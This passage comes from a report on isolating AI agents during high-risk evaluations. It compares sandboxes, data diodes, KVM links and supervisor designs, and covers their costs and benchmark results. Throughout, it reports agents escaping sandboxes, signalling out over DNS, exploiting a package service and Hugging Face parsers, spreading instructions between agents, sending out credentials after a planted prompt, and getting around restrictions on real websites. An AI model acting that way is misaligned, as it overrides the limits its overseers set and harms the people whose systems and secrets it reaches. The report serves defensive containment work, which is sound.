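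The institute paused its highest-risk tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it had resumed most of its testing.

Green also describes a September case in which an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to communicate with an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of the model. Network operators often leave address lookups open because much other software depends on them. If an operator blocks web traffic but forgets lookups, a two-way path remains. An inward diode blocks both without the operator having to think of either.

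Green's main concern is how agents affect one another. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green argues that the OpenAI incident contained both halves of a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself: a message that takes control of an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. The agents were in separate sandboxes, but instructions left in the shared package store changed what other agents did. Green expects that email, chat or shared documents could connect personal assistants in the same way.

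One-way hardware, like a software sandbox, can let a harmful instruction spread between agents. If two agents sit in separate zones and an inward diode supplies both with the same documents, neither can write to the other. But if one agent's output becomes the other's input, even through a one-way link, a harmful instruction can follow the same path. Links that form a loop could carry it back to where it started. The operator therefore has to check how all the agents and shared services are connected, as well as each boundary.

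### Designs between a sandbox and a diode

Some researchers want to keep the flexibility of a sandbox but rely less on the host's ordinary software. *Guillotine* (2025), by Mickens, Radway and Netravali, proposes a hypervisor for AI models powerful enough to threaten humanity, by accident or malice. The paper argues that this hypervisor can reuse familiar methods for running virtual machines but also needs new forms of isolation, because a dangerous AI may search the hypervisor and the underlying hardware for weaknesses.

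Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), which Mickens directs, compares the proposal to a nuclear power plant's containment structures. The system would have an air gap, hardware enforcement and emergency fail-safes. The hypervisor would still be part of the trusted computing base, but its failure wouldn't immediately open a path to the internet.

This is a sensible response to the evidence on virtual machines, because it assumes that the software may fail. But OpenAI's experience shows a weakness in the emergency measures, which is that a person or an automatic system has to decide to use them. When the alert came on 27 June, OpenAI could have stopped the test with an ordinary command, and a more drastic switch would not have changed the decision about whether to stop it.

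*Airlock* (2026) starts from a narrower question. Can the rules on an agent's behaviour, and the record of what it did, survive after the agent has taken over both its sandbox and the host's operating system? The design uses two confidential virtual machines:

1. The agent works in one of them.
2. A supervisor runs in the other. It enforces the rules and keeps the log.
3. Every request for an outside file or network connection has to go through the supervisor.
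4. The hardware separates the two virtual machines from each other and shields both from the host.
5. Attestation, a form of proof based on the hardware, confirms which software the supervisor is running and which agent it is paired with.

An agent that gains full control of its own virtual machine still can't change the rules or erase the log. If the supervisor shared the agent's virtual machine, as it does in some designs, the agent could do both. The guarantee holds only if the supervisor, the processor and the platform's trusted components all remain secure. That is more to trust than a few optical parts, but much less than a complete host operating system.

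Airlock and an outward diode that sends each log entry to a separate machine both keep an agent from deleting entries after it has taken over its own computer. The diode gives stronger protection against attacks from the agent's side, since the log machine can be physically separate. But it passes whatever the sender transmits, so it can't refuse a request. Airlock's supervisor can read each request and reject it, which makes it closer to a guard.

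In the OpenAI incident, a supervisor like this might have kept control of the two agents that took over their virtual machines on 9 July, but it wouldn't necessarily have kept them off the internet. If its rules had allowed requests to the package service, an agent could still have exploited a flaw in that service. To prevent this, the supervisor would have had to recognise from the request's content that it was an attack, which is difficult.

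### Australian guidance on testing agents

The Australian Signals Directorate responded to the OpenAI incident within days, advising organisations on 24 July to isolate agents, strictly control how systems interact and use overlapping layers of protection.

On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate published more specific advice in *Securing AI testing environments*. It covers high-risk tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with the model's safeguards reduced or turned off. OpenAI's test met both descriptions. The guidance does not cover agents in everyday use. It warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

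The key actions it lists are working out how an agent might misuse its tools and access, limiting permissions, rehearsing emergency shutdowns and learning from earlier incidents. Credentials should be short-lived and easy to cancel. If OpenAI had applied that advice, it would have weakened the shared login that the agents used for months.

None of these key actions involves one-way hardware, although the same agency requires diodes evaluated to a high level on one-way connections to SECRET networks. The actions suit how companies test agents today, often on cloud services and with some need for network access. An operator could combine them with a diode. If the diode only let data out, emergency shutdown would need particular care, because no stop command could come in over the link.

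### What attackers can still reach on the hardware side

With a diode, the guarantee that data flows only one way doesn't depend on the sandbox's code. The system's security still depends on the equipment, software and people around the diode. The most exposed part is usually the parser, the code that reads incoming data and works out its structure, because it has to process whatever arrives. A short transfer program such as pydiode has less code for an attacker to exploit. Flaws in a KVM device or a guard can also be exploited, as earlier sections described.

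A takeover of the receiving computer is worse for containment when the link points outward. If malicious data takes over the computer behind an inward diode, the attacker's code is inside the zone but can't send data back through the diode. If an agent takes over the computer beyond an outward diode, the agent's code runs outside the zone, possibly on its supervisors' network. A machine that receives an agent's logs should therefore accept only a simple format and have as few connections as possible.

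The Hugging Face break-in was an attack on a parser. The agents uploaded datasets that made the company's servers disclose secrets or run commands when processing the files. A one-way link would have been enough to deliver a harmful file to the parser, but the agents also needed a way to receive the secrets.

Management connections can bypass the diode. The simplest optical diodes have nothing to configure, but many commercial systems include a computer on each side that administrators have to update and monitor. If one administrative network connects to both computers, data can travel around the diode in either direction. Using a separate administrative computer for each side avoids this.

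Wiring errors are easier to find than most software mistakes, but they can be just as serious. If a technician installs an inward diode backwards, it lets secrets out and keeps data from coming in, though the operator would probably soon notice that nothing was arriving. An extra cable that bypasses the diode is more dangerous because everything continues to work. OpenAI warns that small, unrelated changes can open gaps in a network over days or weeks, and changes to cabling can do the same. Someone should therefore trace the cables and try to send test data in the forbidden direction regularly, not only on the day of installation.

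An operator also has to trust the supply chain. A hidden transmitter in the receiving half of a diode could break its one-way guarantee. The German certificate for the Arbit diode requires delivery in person, which reduces this risk, but cheap KVM devices come with no such assurance. Few buyers can take a device apart and recognise everything inside it, but a simple diode has fewer parts to examine than a server or a processor.

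If an inward diode keeps finished work inside the zone, someone will eventually want to carry it out on a removable drive. The drive can bring malware in and take secrets out, bypassing the diode. An operator who expects regular exports should provide a controlled path for them, such as an outward link through a guard, even though this weakens the isolation.

Staff are the remaining weakness. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine request for help, but its set-up steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Neither the employee nor the model detected the attack, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped it. An inward diode would have provided the network limit.

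But hardware can't stop an employee from connecting a cable, carrying out a drive or approving a bad file. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. People who approve exports from a closed zone may well develop the same habit. The operator can limit the damage by separating duties, so that anyone who reads the agent's output needs a second person to change the wiring or remove a drive.

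## What the isolation costs in capability, time and money

A data diode at the edge of a closed zone cuts the agent off from the live internet and usually from the best commercial models, but the agent keeps its command line and other tools because they run inside the zone. A KVM link can leave the operated computer online, but the agent loses its direct tools and can only read the screen as an image. An agent behind both has both sets of restrictions.

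### Working without direct tools

Many programs offer an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can send them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) explains that an API accepts precise instructions, whereas the effect of a click depends on the window layout, the timing and settings the agent may not see. But a screen gives access to almost any application, including old ones that have no API. The paper recommends using structured commands where they are good enough and the screen where they are not. An agent behind a KVM link can't choose between them because it can only use the screen.

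*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested screen-only and command-line agents on the same 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, with the same starting files and automatic checks of the result. Screen-only agents could click, drag, scroll and type in the visible applications. Command-line agents had to use a library of ready-made commands for each application, and the rules barred them from writing their own scripts to change the results.

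| Model | Screen only | Ready-made commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% in 456 s | 24.3% in 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% in 346 s | 24.3% in 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% in 245 s | 25.2% in 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% in 188 s |

Agents using the screen did better, but mainly because the command library was incomplete. Its commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions the checks tested. When Zhou and colleagues added the missing commands, the best command-line score rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. They treat this as an upper limit, since they used the checks to decide what to add. The experiment may still understate what a screen-only agent loses, because an ordinary agent with a command line could have written a script wherever the library lacked a command.

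Results also depended on the kind of work. With the original library, GPT-5.4 using the screen beat GPT-5.5 using commands by 88.2% to 35.3% on web tasks and by 78.1% to 46.9% on presentations. GPT-5.5 using commands did better on computer-aided design, by 67.3% to 46.9%, and on text documents, by 64.1% to 51.3%, where the finished file has a regular structure that a command can edit directly.

A newer experiment comes closer to measuring how much performance agents lose by using a screen. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, built software for four tasks, such as navigating a simulated building and marking objects in a video. Google's Gemini Flash models performed the same operations either through a screen or through text commands. The scores differed by at most four points, and the screen version scored higher on two of the four tasks. These are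 not office tasks, but the results suggest that current models lose little by using a screen when it offers the same operations as the commands.

Screen-only agents have improved quickly. OpenAI's early research preview scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop applications, and 58.1% on WebArena, which uses websites. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% among models with no access to code or to a text description of the screen. The best system of any kind scored 90.2%. In September, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) reported 91.6% for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on a representative set of 50 OSWorld tasks. The published human score on the original OSWorld is about 72%.

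Longer tasks leave more room for failure. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June, the best agent earned 54.8% of the available marks, and in September, GPT-6 Astra earned 76.9% on a selection of 52 tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra in a set-up that resembles a KVM link. The agent program had a command line on its own virtual machine but could use a separate desktop only through screenshots, keyboard and mouse.

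Agents use a command line heavily when they have one. Terminal commands made up 24.7% of all actions in the June tests of *OSWorld 2.0*, and GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, files and APIs. Over a KVM link, the agent can still type commands into a terminal window, but the output comes back as a picture. Reading a 10,000-line log on a screen that shows 50 lines takes 200 screenshots. The agent would do better to type a search command and read only the matching lines, but it still could not copy the exact text to the model host.

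Extra tools don't always help. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which strong models called the available tools on only 36.3% of tasks. It also cites work in which carelessly adding tools made a screen-based agent perform worse. An agent that rarely uses its tools loses less capability when it moves to a KVM link.

### Reading everything from a picture

An agent copying an invoice total of £1,170 gets the exact digits if it has access to the file. If it sees the invoice through a capture card, it has to recognise the digits in an image and may read the 7 as a 1.

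*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer every version of a question correctly on repeated tries. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

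Those percentages are not error rates for computer use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from standalone questions that at least one model had already got wrong, while an agent can look at the screen again and correct a mistake. The high scores on OSWorld also show that models can usually read an ordinary desktop well enough to finish a short task. The most important finding for a KVM link is that more thinking does little to fix a misread picture. Larger text, a second screenshot or an on-screen check, such as a spreadsheet total that must match the invoice, would probably help more.

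A KVM link also removes aids that some agents rely on. Many web agents receive a text description of a page's buttons and fields, or a screenshot with each element labelled. In *ComponentBench* (2026), agents with either aid typically needed about as many steps as a person. GPT-5 mini, a small model working from pixels alone, completed 48.9% of tasks, but only 19.0% in as few steps as a person. Larger models need such aids less.

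Keyboard and mouse input can also go wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues sent 94 kinds of keyboard and mouse action through widely used software, and 11 did not arrive correctly. For example, it typed ">" in place of "<" and dropped accented letters. The program that ran one Gemini agent scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down. After corrections to the input software, all 94 actions passed in five repeated tests. A KVM device needs similar tests because it sends key presses, and the operated computer's keyboard layout determines which characters appear. With no other connection to the computer, the agent would detect an error only if it was visible on the screen.

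### A weaker model inside the zone

If no data can leave a closed zone, the model has to run inside it. An AI company can use its own best model there, but most other organisations need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

On short tasks, the main loss is speed. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, matched one setting of GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld at 89.6%, but took 444 seconds per task compared with 101. On the longer tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, Kimi K3 earned 28.5% of the marks at its highest reasoning setting and took about 80 minutes per task, while GPT-6 Astra earned 76.9% in about 21 minutes. The other open-weight models in the comparison did worse than Kimi K3.

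Times on an operator's own servers would differ, and newer open models may score higher, but the 48-point gap is much larger than any loss from the screen in the matched experiments. For an organisation without its own leading model, that gap may be the main reason not to put an inward diode around an agent that does long, complicated work. It matters much less for sorting invoices, which a weaker model may do well.

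### Fifty steps

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) found that agents often took tens of minutes to do tasks that take a person a few minutes. Most of the delay came from calls to the model, and even the best agents used 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Agents are faster now, but the model still takes most of the time. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, an average task took 89.5 seconds, and the operated computer accounted for about 14 of them.

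On the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra at its "high" reasoning setting took an average of 914 seconds and 51.3 steps, or 17.8 seconds per step. Each step was one round of the agent loop and contained about three actions. At that speed, the baseline for a 50-step task is 891 seconds, or nearly 15 minutes.

The table adds three possible delays to that baseline. The KVM figure is the typical 4K video delay Sipeed gives for its device, and the other two are assumptions.

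| Arrangement | Extra time per step | Time for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | None | 14 min 51 s |
| KVM link | 0.1 s | 14 min 56 s |
| Guard that inspects each screenshot | 2 s | 16 min 31 s |
| Person who approves each step | 30 s | 39 min 51 s |

The KVM delay is too small to matter. The virtual machines in common use take 2 to 3 seconds to return a screenshot after an action, mostly because of a deliberate pause that lets the application respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a version that returned screenshots in 2 to 28 milliseconds, but GPT-6 Astra's average time on OSWorld rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The agent sometimes received a screenshot before a window had opened and had to ask for another. A KVM link's delay could replace a small part of the usual pause.

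Restrictions on how the agent works can slow it more than the hardware does. If an operator requires a screenshot after every action, perhaps to keep a complete record, the agent can no longer group several actions into one step. In a test of this rule on OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra kept its score of 91.6%, but its average time rose 44%, from 127 to 183 seconds.

For comparison, people in *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark covering computers and phones, averaged 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task, or about 3 seconds per step. At that rate, a person would finish 50 steps in two and a half minutes. Spending 30 seconds approving each of the agent's steps would take about ten times as long as doing the work, though this is only a rough guide because the tasks were different.

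A closed zone adds no delay per step, because the whole loop runs inside it, but it does add delay when data enters or leaves. If staff take 15 minutes to approve the invoices on the way in and another 15 to approve the finished table, the job takes half an hour longer whether the agent needs 50 steps or 5,000. Closed zones therefore suit large batches better than small requests.

### Copies of packages and websites

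An agent without the live internet can use a mirror, a local copy of the outside material that it needs. Software packages are the easiest case. Suppose the agent has to read invoices in a spreadsheet format and needs a package for it. Staff would supply it in roughly this way:

1. They choose the package and a particular version.
2. They find every other package that this version depends on.
3. They download the files to a computer outside the zone and check them.
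4. They send the files through the inward diode to a package server in the zone.
5. The agent installs the package from that server with its usual command.

If step 2 misses one package, the installation fails and the agent has to wait for the next import. Staff could copy an entire public collection instead, which avoids most gaps but brings in far more code than anyone can check. Either kind of mirror goes out of date, so someone has to import new versions, remove packages with known security flaws, and make sure the remaining packages still work together.

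Static websites, such as software manuals, are also easy to copy. Interactive ones need a working substitute with its own accounts and database. *OSWorld 2.0* uses 31 such substitutes, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and keep histories that a test can't reproduce. Names, dates and amounts agree across the substitute sites, so an agent can trace a travel expense from an email receipt to a bank statement.

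Their sites can change during a task. In some tests, a new email arrives while the agent is working and changes what it has to do, and a simulated user answers questions from a fixed set of facts. Somebody has to plan each of these events. An agent could practise on a copy of an airline's website, but it could not buy a real ticket there or see a seat sale that the airline announced this morning. A mirror also cannot produce a reply from a real supplier.

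Many desktop tasks don't need the live internet. Aggarwal and colleagues had three people review the 369 original OSWorld tasks and kept a task only if all three agreed that it did not depend on a live public service. They kept 295, or 80%. OSWorld is not a representative sample of office work, and some of the tasks they kept still need files to arrive before the agent starts. But the result suggests that an operator should check which tasks need the internet before ruling out a closed zone as impractical.

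### Why laboratories had allowed internet access

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations in October 2026. During the suspension, evaluators can't learn how a model behaves on real websites unless they can test it on a sufficiently accurate mirror.

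According to OpenAI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute connected its cybersecurity tests to the internet so that agents could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to those of a real attacker. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the connection, and it considers this omission a possible cause of the unauthorised actions that followed.

The institute also concluded that OpenAI's model did not need either of its two such actions to complete the task. A mirror of common security tools might therefore have preserved much of the test. The test would have been less realistic, however, because a real attacker can search the whole internet for something the test's designers did not expect.

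Irregular's tests show another difficulty with imitation sites. The company gave a fictional target a name that happened to match a real website's address. The model acted as if it were offline and attacked the real site as part of the exercise.

OpenAI said in August that it would review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects for isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It did not propose a general ban on internet access. Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting company Accenture goes further and considers an air gap no longer optional for testing the models with the strongest cybersecurity skills (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). The article does not estimate what this would cost.

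### Staff, patches and repairs

The hardware may be a small part of the total cost, unless an operator buys one of the most expensive diodes, because staff have to run the boundary for as long as it exists.

If an agent in a closed zone completes 20 long tasks each working day and a person spends six minutes reviewing each result before it leaves, the review takes two hours a day. At $60 an hour, that costs $120 a day, or $30,000 over 250 working days. Aggarwal and colleagues measured an average model cost of $7.39 per long task for GPT-6 Astra at its "high" setting, or about $148 for 20. The review would therefore add roughly 80% to the cost of the model, not counting imports, mirrors or repairs. Results in a fixed format would reduce the review cost, because a program could check most of them.

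Security updates must be imported regularly, which is easy to neglect. If staff bring them in once a month, a flaw that becomes public the day after an import stays unpatched for almost a month. An outside attacker may find the flaw hard to use because they get no reply from the zone, but the agent is already inside and doesn't have that difficulty, as OpenAI's agents showed with the known Linux flaw. Isolation therefore doesn't make patching less urgent when the agent is the threat. Staff also need to test each update, since a faulty one could stop a machine they can't easily reach.

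Repairs are difficult for the same reason. Suppose the agent program freezes at night. Over a single diode, an engineer at home can either see the error message or send a restart command, but not both. Someone may have to travel to the site, and the work stops until they arrive.

A network-connected KVM device would let the engineer see the screen and restart the computer from home, but it would also create a two-way path around the diode. Automating the simplest repairs inside the zone is safer. A small separate device can restart a computer that stops responding, and the computer can restore itself from a clean copy of its disk. The operator can also keep a spare machine ready. None of this helps if the diode or the power supply fails, so an organisation that depends on the agent every hour needs staff nearby.

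Several organisations could share these fixed costs. According to Alspach, the technology company World Wide Technology already runs a centre where customers can test AI models away from live systems. A shared centre would need strong separation between its customers, and each customer would have to trust the centre's staff.

### Which work fits which arrangement

A closed zone suits the invoice task but not the flight booking. Most other jobs fall between these two, and the operator has to decide which loss matters least.

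| Arrangement | Work that suits it | Work that suffers most | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox with an internet connection | Booking, shopping and live research | Tests of agents skilled at hacking | Weaker containment |
| KVM link to an online computer | Browsing untrusted sites, or using old software without an API | Editing many files, or copying long exact text | Direct tools and exact data |
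| Closed zone with an inward diode | Analysis for people who work inside the zone | Anything that has to send results out | The best commercial models, plus repairs without feedback |
| Closed zone with an outward diode | Sorting or converting a fixed batch that isn't secret | Work that needs new data or corrections | Complete preparation before the zone closes |
| Diodes in both directions with a guard | Repeated jobs with results in a fixed format | Free-form reports, program code and live websites | Building and staffing the guard |

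Software development is a hard case. An agent in a closed zone keeps its command line and can write and test code if the packages it needs are already there. But it loses access to new packages and online discussions, and its finished code is difficult for a guard to inspect. An inward diode suits a team that will use the software inside the zone, but a team that has to publish every change would probably spend so long on review that a well-configured sandbox would make more sense.

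None of the benchmarks above ran an agent through a data diode or a KVM device. Aggarwal and colleagues timed only virtual machines. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference between using screens and using commands, but not the effects of a capture card's picture quality or a certified isolator's restrictions. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks through a virtual display, a KVM device and a pair of diodes with a guard, then compare success, time and staff hours. Without such a test, the five extra seconds for a 50-step task over a KVM link are only an estimate, and we have no comparable estimate of how often a capture card would cause the agent to misread the screen.
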